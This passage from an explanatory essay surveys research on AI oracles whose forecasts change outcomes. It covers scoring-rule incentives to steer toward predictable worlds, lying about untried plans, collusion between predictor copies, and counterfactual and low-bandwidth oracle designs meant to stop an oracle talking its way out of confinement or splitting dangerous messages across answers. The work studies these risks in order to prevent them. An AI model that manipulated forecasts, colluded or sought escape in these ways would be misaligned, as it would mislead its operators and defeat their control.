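When people act to prevent what an oracle forecasts, the oracle has an incentive to reassure them. Suppose an honest forecast of a severe season would be 80 per cent, and each 10-point increase in the announced figure lowers the true chance by 2 points because people take precautions. The oracle then scores best by reporting about 76 per cent, which raises the true chance to about 81 per cent. It plays down the danger because a better-protected population would be harder to predict. The effect is small here, but a health ministry would probably not look for it,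 since the forecast is still alarming.

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error for other scoring rules and any number of outcomes. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p. In simplified form, their bound is

error ≤ (slope of f) × (steepness of G) ÷ (curvature of G).

The slope measures how much the report influences the outcome. The steepness of G measures how much the expert gains when the honest answer shifts towards a probability that scores better, and so the incentive to shift it. The curvature measures how much score the expert loses by misreporting. With the quadratic rule and two outcomes, steepness divided by curvature is the report's distance from one half, which is at most one half, so the error can't exceed half the slope. With a slope of 0.2, the report may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. Simulations in the paper reached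 this limit for slopes up to 0.5.

With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as they like by picking a rule with high curvature and low steepness. Such rules work by making the penalty for a misreport grow exponentially with the reported probability. If the slope may be as high as 1 and the designer allows an error of only 0.01, the paper's formula implies that a small misreport lowers the expected score about 130,000 times as much near two-thirds as near one half. Training a model on such a score would do little to make it accurate near one half. The paper proves that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. When there are several fixed points, the expert still prefers either the highest or the lowest.

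With three or more outcomes, even the impractical solution fails. If the ministry asks for the chances of a mild, a moderate and a severe season, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the oracle's influence. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear reaction functions, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, and in half the cases it was between about 0.04 and 0.14. These are toy models, and nobody has measured the slope for a real ministry's forecasts. If the slope were near zero, as with the swab in the sealed tube, the errors would be near zero too.

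### Settling for a forecast that nobody would revise

The trouble so far comes from choosing the report and its consequences together. An alternative standard keeps the consequences fixed. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have scored better in the world that results from announcing it. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points, so a stable prediction is honest.

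Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any improvement in a predictor's results into learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper has been announcing a 90 per cent chance of a run and considers announcing 100. If the chance stayed at 90 per cent, the new report would score 0.80 instead of 0.82, a loss of 0.02 from learning. But the announcement raises the chance to 94.6 per cent and the score to 0.892, a gain of 0.092 from steering. A developer who counts only learning will reject the change.

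Ordinary retraining comes close to doing this. The developer announces a forecast, observes how often the event happens, announces that frequency next time, and repeats. If the bank's newspaper starts at 50 per cent, the true chance is 47.6 per cent. Announcing 47.6 makes it 44.6, and the series falls towards 10. Starting at 70 per cent, the series goes to 71.8, then 73.8, and rises towards 90. The fixed point at 60 per cent is also stable by the definition, but any error moves the series away from it. Oesterheld and colleagues find that some other procedures also lead to fixed points or close to them, including prediction markets in which no single trader has much influence.

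They regard this as a possible route to safer oracles, because the forecast is honest and nothing selects the fixed point for a purpose. Depositors might object that their bank's survival now depends on the figure with which training began. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, who also worked on the earlier paper, describes a dilemma for a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. A predicted rise makes people buy and a predicted fall makes them sell, so either prediction would come true. To pick the one better for humanity, the oracle would need to know what is better for humanity, and people proposed oracles partly to avoid having to specify that. If it instead picks the prediction it expects to be most accurate, it will favour predictable worlds, and Rubi and Johannes point out that the most predictable ones may contain no living humans.

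Stable forecasts can also be useless. Perdomo constructs a case in which a predictor passes every calibration test but explains none of the variation in outcomes, even though other predictors would have led to outcomes they could forecast well. The bank's honest forecast of 60 per cent is a milder example, scoring only 0.52 when a coin toss would score 0.50. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because a stable forecast generates data that never count against it.

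### How far can text move people?

All these errors grow with an answer's influence, so it matters how much an answer can change what people do. The best evidence concerns deliberate persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had each prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

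The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters, or about 13 points more than the neutral chat. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

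Developers had prompted these systems to persuade, which nobody would do with an oracle, and the figures record changes of opinion after a quarter of an hour, not actions such as withdrawing money during a bank run. The figures therefore indicate what text can do when it is selected for its effect. They don't measure the influence of a plain forecast, which might be smaller, or much larger where readers already trust the source and have money at stake.

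Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage in persuasion came from supplying more information faster. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. An oracle that prints only a probability would lack most of this persuasive power. But an oracle held to ten printed pages, the limit Bostrom suggested for an answer, could still write more than the AI did in a typical conversation, which was roughly 1,800 words over a median of six replies.

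An explanation also weakens the guarantee that fixed points seem to offer, because readers react to the wording as well as the number, and scoring rules grade only the number. An oracle might announce a 10 per cent chance of a bank run in language that soothes depositors or makes them nervous, and each wording has its own reaction function with its own fixed points. If training selects wordings for the scores that follow, an oracle could steer the outcome through its wording and still report a probability that is exactly right.

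### What is wrong with a prophecy that comes true?

King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that the accuracy of a self-fulfilling prediction, such as the bank forecast, is part of the problem because it hides mistakes. They imagine two police captains who receive software predictions of where crime will be high. Neither knows that a bug has made the predictions practically random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the predictions look good and the captain sees no sign of the bug. The other changes which officers patrol there but not how many, which doesn't make the predictions come true. She notices that they fail and can report the fault.

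A medical prediction can also contribute to the death it predicts. If tests suggest that a patient in a coma will do badly, the medical team may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody then learns whether the tests were wrong. King and Mertens stress that such deaths are no evidence for the tests, though a doctor who sees many of them may come to trust the tests more. If developers also use the outcomes as training data, the error carries over into later predictions.

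Suppose the newspaper's AI declares runs certain at twenty similar banks, and about nineteen of them then have one. A rival that honestly announced a 10 per cent chance of a run at each of twenty such banks would have seen about two runs and earned a lower average score. A regulator who compared the two records would keep the newspaper's AI, even though its forecasts had broken about nineteen banks.

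Nobody tends to take responsibility for the outcome either, since the forecaster can say it only made a prediction and the people who acted can say they only relied on it. King and Mertens trace this to what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something as fixed and predictable although their own use of the prediction affects it. Their criticism also covers good outcomes. In a well-known experiment of the 1960s, researchers chose a fifth of a school's pupils at random and told teachers that these pupils were about to bloom intellectually. The chosen pupils gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, though no teacher had decided to favour a randomly chosen group.

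A comparison group in which nobody uses the predictions can reveal the effect, but King and Mertens concede that people often have to make practical decisions before they can study one. Knowing the reaction function would help more directly. If the oracle told the regulator that 10 and 90 per cent would each come true once published, the regulator could choose between them and take responsibility for the choice. King and Mertens doubt that a figure chosen this way is still a prediction once everybody knows how it was chosen. That seems too strict in the bank's case, since 10 per cent would remain accurate as long as depositors who learned of the choice reacted the same way. They might well react differently, though, and then the regulator would need a new reaction function.

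## Does asking about each plan separately remove the incentive to mislead?

Suppose the chance of a severe influenza season is 20 per cent if a ministry closes schools and 80 per cent if it doesn't. If the ministry closes schools whenever the announced chance reaches 50 per cent, every announcement will be false, because announcing 50 per cent or more reduces the chance to 20 and announcing less leaves it at 80. The ministry can avoid this by asking separately how likely a severe season is with schools closed and with schools open. The answers, 20 and 80 per cent, stay correct whatever the ministry then does.

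These two answers make up a conditional forecast, which gives the expected outcome of each plan if people carry it out. The forecast still influences the season because it helps people decide whether to close the schools. But each question assumes a particular plan, so announcing the forecast changes neither answer if it affects the season only through the choice of plan.

### When does fixing the plan remove the effect?

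Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij worked out the conditions in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Their main example is a deliberately crude model of Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Cases are certain to be low with distancing and high without it, so no single probability can be right, just as with the school closures. If the forecaster instead gives a forecast for each policy, saying that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, the policy makers choose distancing, cases stay low, and the forecast is correct.

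This works because every causal path from the forecast to the outcome runs through the plan. The true probabilities for each plan are then the same whatever the forecaster announces, so exactly one forecast is correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij also prove that if the causal diagram contains any path from forecast to outcome that bypasses the plan, some pattern of reactions that fits the diagram leaves no correct forecast. That is a worst case, and a weak effect that bypasses the plan may do little harm, since some forecast will still be correct once announced if the probabilities change smoothly in response to it.

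Even when the oracle is asked about one plan at a time, its forecast can easily affect how well people carry out that plan. Suppose more nurses volunteer for the vaccination drive when the oracle predicts that it will go well, so that announcing a probability of success p makes the true probability 0.4 + 0.4p. Announcing 0.9 then makes the true probability 0.76, and the only forecast that is accurate once announced is two-thirds. The oracle therefore has the same incentives within a single plan that led the newspaper's AI to declare a bank run certain.

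A vague description of the plan can have the same result. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what she would order. A forecast that she won't enjoy a place can lead her to order something cheap there, which affects whether she enjoys it. She can ask about each dish separately, but her list of questions would be much longer.

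The ministry could likewise ask what would happen for each plan and each number of volunteers. Each answer would then assume a fixed number of volunteers, so it couldn't affect the outcome it predicts by changing how many nurses volunteer. But officials don't choose that number. To use the answers they would need to forecast it, and the nurses might read that forecast too. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij concede that their condition may be hard to justify in practice. They mention another approach, used by Covid forecasters in Germany and Poland, of forecasting only over periods so short that new public-health measures would barely affect the figures. A minister couldn't use such short forecasts to learn what closing schools for four weeks would do.

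### Carrying out a plan and learning that somebody chose it

"If we close the schools" can mean "if we were to close them, with everything else about the season as it is", which is what the minister wants to know. It can also mean "in seasons when we close them", which is what the records show. The two meanings differ whenever the thing that prompts a closure also affects the number of infections.

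Suppose half of all seasons are severe, and closing schools prevents 30,000 infections in any season. Suppose also that ministries close schools in 90% of severe seasons and 10% of mild ones.

| | Infections with schools open | Infections with schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe season | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| Mild season | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Average over the seasons in which ministries made that choice | 92,000 | 158,000 |

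An oracle that learned from the bottom row would report that 158,000 people fall ill when schools close and 92,000 when they stay open. Both figures are accurate, but a minister who used them to decide would keep the schools open and cause 30,000 extra infections.

A scoring rule doesn't correct this by itself, because it compares the forecast for closure with what happens in years when the ministry closes the schools. If officials close schools because of alarming hospital reports that the oracle doesn't see, the oracle gets its best score for closure by forecasting 158,000. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij exclude the problem by assuming that nothing affects both the choice of plan and the outcome. In their model, the operator acts on the forecasts alone, so the choice reveals nothing that the forecaster didn't know.

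A ministry can come close to that by telling the oracle, before it answers, everything its officials know. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the expert give a separate answer for each thing the operator might privately observe, such as one for alarming hospital reports and another for reassuring ones. This works if someone can list the possible observations in advance.

### A lie that nobody can check

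A forecaster can gain by misleading the operator even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of plan and the operator has no private information. This is because people carry out only one plan and never see what the others would have done. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson recounts.

An operator wants a project to succeed and always picks the plan with the highest forecast chance of success. Plan 1 would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan 2 with probability 0.25. The forecaster knows all of this. Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. The score is never positive, and closer to zero is better.

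If the forecaster is honest, the operator picks plan 1, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for plan 1, and the true 0.25 for plan 2, the operator picks plan 2. The expected score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The forecaster benefits from the lie, which halves the operator's chance of success. An auditor who checked the forecaster's record over many such projects would find nothing wrong, because a quarter of the projects would succeed, as forecast, and the false figure was for a plan that nobody tried.

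The forecaster gains because plan 2 fails reliably, and predictable outcomes score better, as in the bank run. If two plans would succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the better plan is also the more predictable one, so the forecaster's expected score is highest when the operator chooses it. But if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the worse plan is more predictable and gives the forecaster a higher expected score. The danger is therefore greatest on hard problems, where even the best plan may well fail and many others almost certainly will.

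Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem for an operator who always takes the best-looking plan. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the operator can use it without first writing down which outcomes are good. Under any such rule, the forecaster can sometimes do at least as well by hiding the best plan or misreporting its prospects.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove a related result for operators who may choose plans however they like. In that setting, even the forecast for the plan they carry out can be false. Suppose a cautious ministry adopts a new scheme only if its forecast chance of success is at least 90 per cent, and otherwise keeps the old scheme, which works half the time. The new scheme would work 85 per cent of the time. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the ministry keeps the old scheme and the forecaster scores −0.69. If it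 rounds the figure up to 90 per cent, the ministry adopts the new scheme and the forecaster gets a better score, −0.43. The lie helps the ministry in this case, but only because the ministry's rule was too strict.

A forecaster with private knowledge has another reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) examines economist Robin Hanson's proposal for "decision markets". In these markets, experts take turns revising public forecasts for each plan, and each expert's pay depends on how much the revision improved on the previous forecast. The market cancels payments for plans that nobody carries out.

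In their example, a company wants to know whether solar or wind power would be profitable. The market currently puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind estimate. If she corrects the solar estimate but also claims falsely that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she earns 2/9 under a quadratic rule for that correction. The company is then left with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

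### Choosing by lot

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by giving every plan some chance of being carried out. The operator reads the forecasts, assigns each plan a probability greater than zero, and draws one at random. The forecaster's score is the usual score for that plan divided by the probability of drawing it.

A plan with a 10 per cent chance of being chosen is then scored in one draw out of ten, at ten times the weight, so on average it counts once. The forecaster's expected score is the same as if the operator had tried every plan and scored every forecast. Suppose the operator gives the better-looking of the two plans a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent. Honest forecasts have an expected score of −0.69 for plan 1 and −0.56 for plan 2, which total −1.26 when added before rounding. Reporting 0.2 for plan 1 lowers that plan's expected score to −0.92 and doesn't change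 plan 2's, so the total falls to −1.48. The lie still changes which plan the operator will probably carry out, but this no longer affects the forecaster's expected score.

Chen and colleagues compare the operator to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant never marks. If any question might be marked, and the rarely marked ones count for more, students have reason to prepare for all of them. A genuine lottery also removes the confusion between carrying out a plan and learning that somebody chose it, because no hospital report affects the draw.

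The lottery sometimes makes the operator carry out a bad plan. With the two plans above, this only lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.475. The expected harm is much greater if the list includes an untested live vaccine that might start an epidemic. Chen and colleagues prove that the lottery is necessary in a decision market, and that exceptions are extremely rare with a single expert. If the operator excludes every plan with a catastrophic forecast, the forecaster can rule out any plan by forecasting a catastrophe.

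Hudson doubts that people could commit themselves to such a lottery. A minister who drew the dangerous vaccine would surely draw again, and a forecaster that expected this would again have an incentive to mislead. Training an AI this way is also difficult in practice. If a plan has a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, developers need about a thousand decisions to see its outcome once, and they then have to weight that one outcome by a thousand.

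Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij suggest another approach, which directly removes the reward for predictability when many people base their decisions on the same forecast. Suppose 50 towns read the same forecasts, all adopt plan 2, and report whether it succeeded. The forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed success rate r, minus r(1 − r)/49, an estimate of the squared gap that chance alone would produce. The penalty for an honest forecast averages zero, whether the plan succeeds half the time or a quarter of the time.

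Plan 2 therefore loses its advantage. The forecaster still isn't penalised for lying about a plan that no town adopts, but it doesn't benefit from the lie either. The calculation assumes that the towns' outcomes are independent, which is a poor assumption for neighbouring towns in an epidemic.

### Paying the forecaster when the plan works

An operator could also reward good results. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that asks an expert to recommend a plan and predict its outcome, and then follows the recommendation. They first show that rewarding accuracy would work badly. Suppose the best plan could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while another plan leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under their version of the quadratic rule, an honest prediction scores 0.1 on average for the best plan and 1 for the bad one, so an expert rewarded for accuracy recommends the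 bad plan.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving or selling the expert shares in the operator's project. For example, each share might pay 1 if the project succeeds, with equal numbers on sale at every price from 0 to 1. An expert who thinks plan 1 will succeed half the time buys all the shares priced below 0.5, which reveals the estimate. The expected profit is half the square of the chance of success, or 0.125 for plan 1 and about 0.03 for plan 2. The expert therefore recommends plan 1 and has no reason to understate its chances. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if the operator consults several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who did so would profit from its failure.

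They prove that every scheme that never rewards a bad recommendation has essentially this form. Besides the recommendation and the operator's private evidence, such a scheme can give the expert a strict reason for honesty only about the recommended plan's expected utility, the average value of its outcomes to the operator. A minister might learn that vaccination is worth 60 points on a scale of public benefit, but the payment gives the expert no reason to be truthful about how likely the hospitals are to overflow. Rewarding that detail too would tempt some experts to recommend whichever plan's details are easier to predict.

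Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij found a way to avoid this problem when the operator knows beforehand that the plans differ in value by at least some amount. The operator rewards success and adds an accuracy bonus that is always smaller than that minimum difference. The two plans above differ by 0.25, so a bonus of at most 0.2 can't make plan 2 the better recommendation for the AI, but it does give the AI a reason to forecast plan 1 accurately. An operator who already knows how much the plans differ may not need much advice, though the assumption could be fair when one option is a risky operation and the other is to leave the patient alone.

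Hudson objects that such payments require the operator to say what outcomes are worth, which is notoriously difficult. The outcome might also change the operator's values, or the operator's ability to report them honestly. A more basic problem is that paying by results makes the forecaster an agent that chooses its answers for the outcomes they bring about. That may be acceptable for a consultant with shares in a wind farm, but the people who proposed oracles were trying to avoid giving the AI this kind of stake.

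### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution adds a second predictor, while keeping the symmetric scoring rule and letting the operator take the best plan every time. Both predictors give forecasts for every plan, the operator carries out one plan, and each predictor receives its own score for that plan minus the other's. The two results always add up to zero. An unpredictable plan lowers both scores equally before the subtraction, so neither predictor gains by steering the operator away from it.

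The operator also needs a way to choose when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, the operator believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan and picks the plan that looks best. With the same two plans and the logarithmic rule, this gives the following results.

| What the predictors report | Plan chosen | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
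| Both tell the truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The first reports 0.2 for plan 1, the second tells the truth | 1 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Both report 0.2 for plan 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both report 0.6 for plan 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the lie that used to benefit the liar now loses it about 0.22, because the honest predictor's 0.5 keeps plan 1 in the lead, so the operator carries it out and the false figure is scored. Both predictors lie in the third row, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth, which would put plan 1 back in the lead. In the last row, both predictors oversell plan 2. If either corrected its own figure to 0.25, the other's exaggeration would keep plan 2 in the lead, and the predictor that made the correction would gain about 0.25.

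Hudson proves that this holds generally for two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no predictor would gain by changing only its own, the operator takes the truly best plan, and all the forecasts for that plan are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this. Hudson concludes that developers are very unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident and would have to build in the competition deliberately.

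Forecasts for the rejected plans are less reliable because no score depends on them, though large lies are still risky. Suppose the first predictor reports 0.1 for plan 2 when the truth is 0.25. The second could expose this only by overrating plan 2 enough to get it adopted, say at 0.51, and it would lose more than it gained. If the first had reported 0.01, the second would gain about 0.46 from the same move. The operator therefore gets only a rough estimate of how good the runner-up would have been.

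Hudson shows that a lottery can make those answers honest too, and that with competing predictors the lottery can leave out plans nobody would dare carry out. Under another version of the rule, the operator always carries out a plan on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. In theory this makes every forecast honest, but the slightest error in any forecast then leads the operator to carry out an essentially random plan.

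Competition between predictors also makes long lists of detailed plans manageable. The operator splits the list in half, asks what to expect if the final choice comes from each half, keeps the better half, and repeats. A thousand plans take ten rounds, and Hudson proves that the predictors have no reason to lie in an early round to influence a later one. The operator can also take a shortcut by first asking a separate predictor which plan the operator will end up choosing, then comparing that plan with all the rest taken together.

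### A test with eight plans

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight possible plans and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was under each plan, given eight numbers describing the situation. A simulated operator with randomly generated preferences read the forecasts and usually chose the plan that looked best. Hudson trained predictors for accuracy and deliberately let the training take account of how each forecast affected the operator's choice. This created an incentive to mislead, so that the experiment could test whether competition removes it.

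Without competition, the predictors became very accurate about whichever plan the operator chose. Their accuracy across all eight plans rose at first and then fell sharply. The operator's results stopped improving at about the point where the two measures diverged. Hudson explains that the error is self-reinforcing, because once a predictor is wrong about a plan, it scores better if the operator avoids that plan. Training then discourages any correction that would make the operator more likely to choose it.

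Hudson tried two forms of competition. In one, the predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, it competed against a variant with parts of the network randomly switched off, so their forecasts differed somewhat. Accuracy improved by both measures in each case, and the operator's results kept rising.

A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to mislead. Competition against an exact copy reduced misleading forecasts about as well as training in which forecasts had no effect on the choice of plan, which makes sense because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Competition between differing variants reduced them faster and by more. Hudson suspects this is because the operator ended up trying a wider range of plans.

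The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictors, averaged their forecasts, or trained them on historical data first. But all the experiments took place in a toy world, and Hudson suggests testing more complex environments next, ideally with real data. In the main runs, the simulated operator also had some chance of choosing any plan, whereas the most attractive theorem concerns an operator who always takes the best one. One of the checks came closer by ruling out the worse half of the plans.

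### Predictors that know different things, or agree to lie

The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose the first does, but the second is right only about plan 1 and thinks plan 2 would succeed with probability 0.4, when the truth is 0.25. The operator averages their forecasts, which Hudson allows when there are two predictors. If both report what they believe, the operator picks plan 1 and both score zero. If the first reports 0.1 for plan 1, plan 1's average falls to 0.3, while plan 2's is 0.325. The operator then picks plan 2, and the first predictor scores 0.05 because it knows more about that plan. Like the solar expert, it misled the operator to be rewarded for knowing something its rival didn't.

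If the operator believes the more favourable forecast, this lie is prevented, because the second predictor's honest 0.5 for plan 1 would stand. But the operator would also accept the more optimistic predictor's mistakes. Suppose one predictor holds the solar market's old beliefs, 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the other knows that solar's chance is 1/3. The operator believes the 2/3 and builds the solar plant, although neither predictor has lied. The operator has chosen a plan partly because of the error in its forecast, which is the optimiser's curse again.

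Hudson worries less about this when both predictors come from one model, and the variants in the experiments did not become dishonest. Two predictors from one model will share most of their knowledge but also most of their mistakes, and competition between them can't correct mistakes they both make.

Copies could also collude. If two predictors agree to report 0.2 for plan 1, each scores zero, just as it would if both were honest. They can't gain jointly by lying, which is an advantage over scoring each separately for accuracy, where the same lie would raise both scores from −0.69 to −0.56. But the scores don't penalise the agreement either, so each predictor's only reason to tell the truth is the prospect of beating the other. A predictor that expected its copy to give the same report would expect to score zero whatever it reported. Hudson's training avoids this by holding the copy's forecasts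 fixed while adjusting the predictor, but that doesn't settle how a capable model would later reason about its copy.

Competition between predictors also may not remove the incentive to mislead when a forecast affects the outcome of the plan it is conditional on. Suppose depositors react to a forecast of a bank run under the central bank's plan, so that the true chance of a run rises by 8 points for every 10 that a predictor adds to its forecast. If 60 per cent is accurate when both predictors announce it, one of them can announce 70 instead and raise the true chance to 68. It is then wrong by 2 points and its rival by 8, so it wins under the quadratic rule. If the true chance rose by only 2 points for every 10, it would reach 62 per cent and the predictor that announced 70 would lose. Under the quadratic rule, neither predictor can win by leaving the honest fixed point as long as the true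 chance moves less than half as far as its forecast.

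## Should the answer describe a world in which it is read or one in which it is not?

Even a forecast for a single plan can change how that plan turns out. For example, more nurses might volunteer for a vaccination drive because the oracle predicts it will succeed. Operators could avoid this by rewarding the oracle only for predicting what happens when nobody sees its answer. The scoring rule then works as intended, because an answer that nobody reads can't affect the outcome.

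### Rewarding only the unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed this idea into a design called the counterfactual oracle. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it would get its highest possible reward by escaping its confinement, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead somebody to release it. If operators always switched the oracle off before reading its answer and gave it no reward, it would have no reason to give the dangerous answer, but it would also have no reason to give a correct one.

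The counterfactual oracle does get a reward, but only on rare occasions:

1. An official asks for something measurable, such as hospital admissions for influenza over the next eight weeks, and specifies where the true figure will appear.
2. The oracle passes its answer to a machine, which then makes a random draw.
3. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, the machine hides the answer from everyone for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The machine waits eight weeks, looks up the true figure and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
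4. Otherwise the machine gives the oracle a reward of zero and switches it off, and only then do officials read the answer.

Write F for the true figure, o for the oracle's answer and S for the scoring rule. The reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erasures count, so the oracle does best by reporting the value of F it expects given that an erasure has happened. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so this value is the same whatever the oracle says. An answer that talks somebody into releasing the oracle gains it nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero when they read it.

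The draw has to come after the answer. If the oracle could tell beforehand that officials would read a particular answer, it would expect a score of zero for that answer whether or not it was right. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* uses the same order for training in general. People label a small random share of the cases a system handles, chosen only after the system has handled them. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) points out that the two ideas are closely related. Supervised learning trains a system on examples with known answers, and a counterfactual oracle does this continually while in use. An erasure means that the draw has picked the current question as a training example.

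### What the causal diagrams show

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analysed the design in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* by drawing arrows from causes to effects. A system can influence the influenza season if a chain of arrows leads from its answer to the season, and it has an incentive to do so if a chain leads from the season to its reward. An ordinary oracle has both chains, because people react to its answer and its reward depends on what happens next.

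| | Can the answer affect the season? | Can the season affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

When officials read the answer, the reward is zero whatever the season is like, so the incentive disappears. After an erasure, the incentive remains but is useless because nobody reads the answer.

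In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the same design as one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual one. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer through either world to the reward.

These conclusions depend on the diagram being right. If a technician can look up erased answers and sometimes mentions them to colleagues, the diagram should include an arrow from answer to season in exactly the episodes that earn a reward. Everitt and colleagues also note that their method assumes a perfectly rational system that reasons about what its decisions cause. They leave open how incentives work for systems that reason in other ways.

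### What erasure costs

If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of erasure and only erased answers are scored, a ministry that asks one question a week will have an answer scored about once every two years. Collecting 500 scored answers would take about 50,000 questions. Raising the chance to 10 per cent cuts this to about 5,000, but officials then lose about one answer in ten, including some they badly need.

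Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions within one draw and add up the scores. A ministry could ask for admissions in 300 towns at once, and an erasure would produce 300 scored answers but leave the ministry without a forecast for any of the towns that week. The ministry can avoid much of that loss by training the oracle on past seasons, which work in the same way because nobody read the oracle's answers before it existed. It would then need erasures mainly to keep the training up to date.

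The scoring program has to be secure, because an oracle whose answer could contain text that corrupts the program could use it to raise its score after an erasure, when no person sees the answer. Limiting answers to a number would make this much harder. The program also needs a true figure to compare the answer with, which restricts what officials can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and enters the result. Similarly, if the ministry wants forecasts for closing schools, it sometimes has to close them without seeing the forecast. This is close to the lottery over plans, and ministers would dislike it for the same reason.

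Officials must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they did, people would read the second oracle's answer in nearly all of the first oracle's scored episodes. The first oracle would then be predicting a world that reacts to a forecast, which the design was supposed to rule out.

Two organisations can cause this problem without meaning to. Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle on the bank whose depositors react to forecasts of a run, and each makes its own 1 per cent draw. When one paper's answer is withheld, depositors almost always still read the other's. If both oracles give the same figure, it is accurate in their scored episodes only if it lies close to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, the bank's old fixed points. Neither oracle gains by changing its own answer, so the pair could settle on about 90 per cent and keep depositors in a panic. If the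 papers knew about each other, they could prevent this by sharing one draw, so that both answers are withheld together.

### Choosing from a short list

The second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. Its operators write a list of permitted answers that they believe could not lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no". The operators could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

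Operators have to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question, and the oracle must optimize only for that reward. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. The same can happen with two oracles. Suppose operators consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second, but if they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

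One advantage of the short list over erasure is that people can judge the results themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a funder who asks the oracle which research project on a list will succeed. The funder pays for the project the oracle names and for another drawn at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This judgement can be entirely subjective, so the operators don't need to define success in advance.

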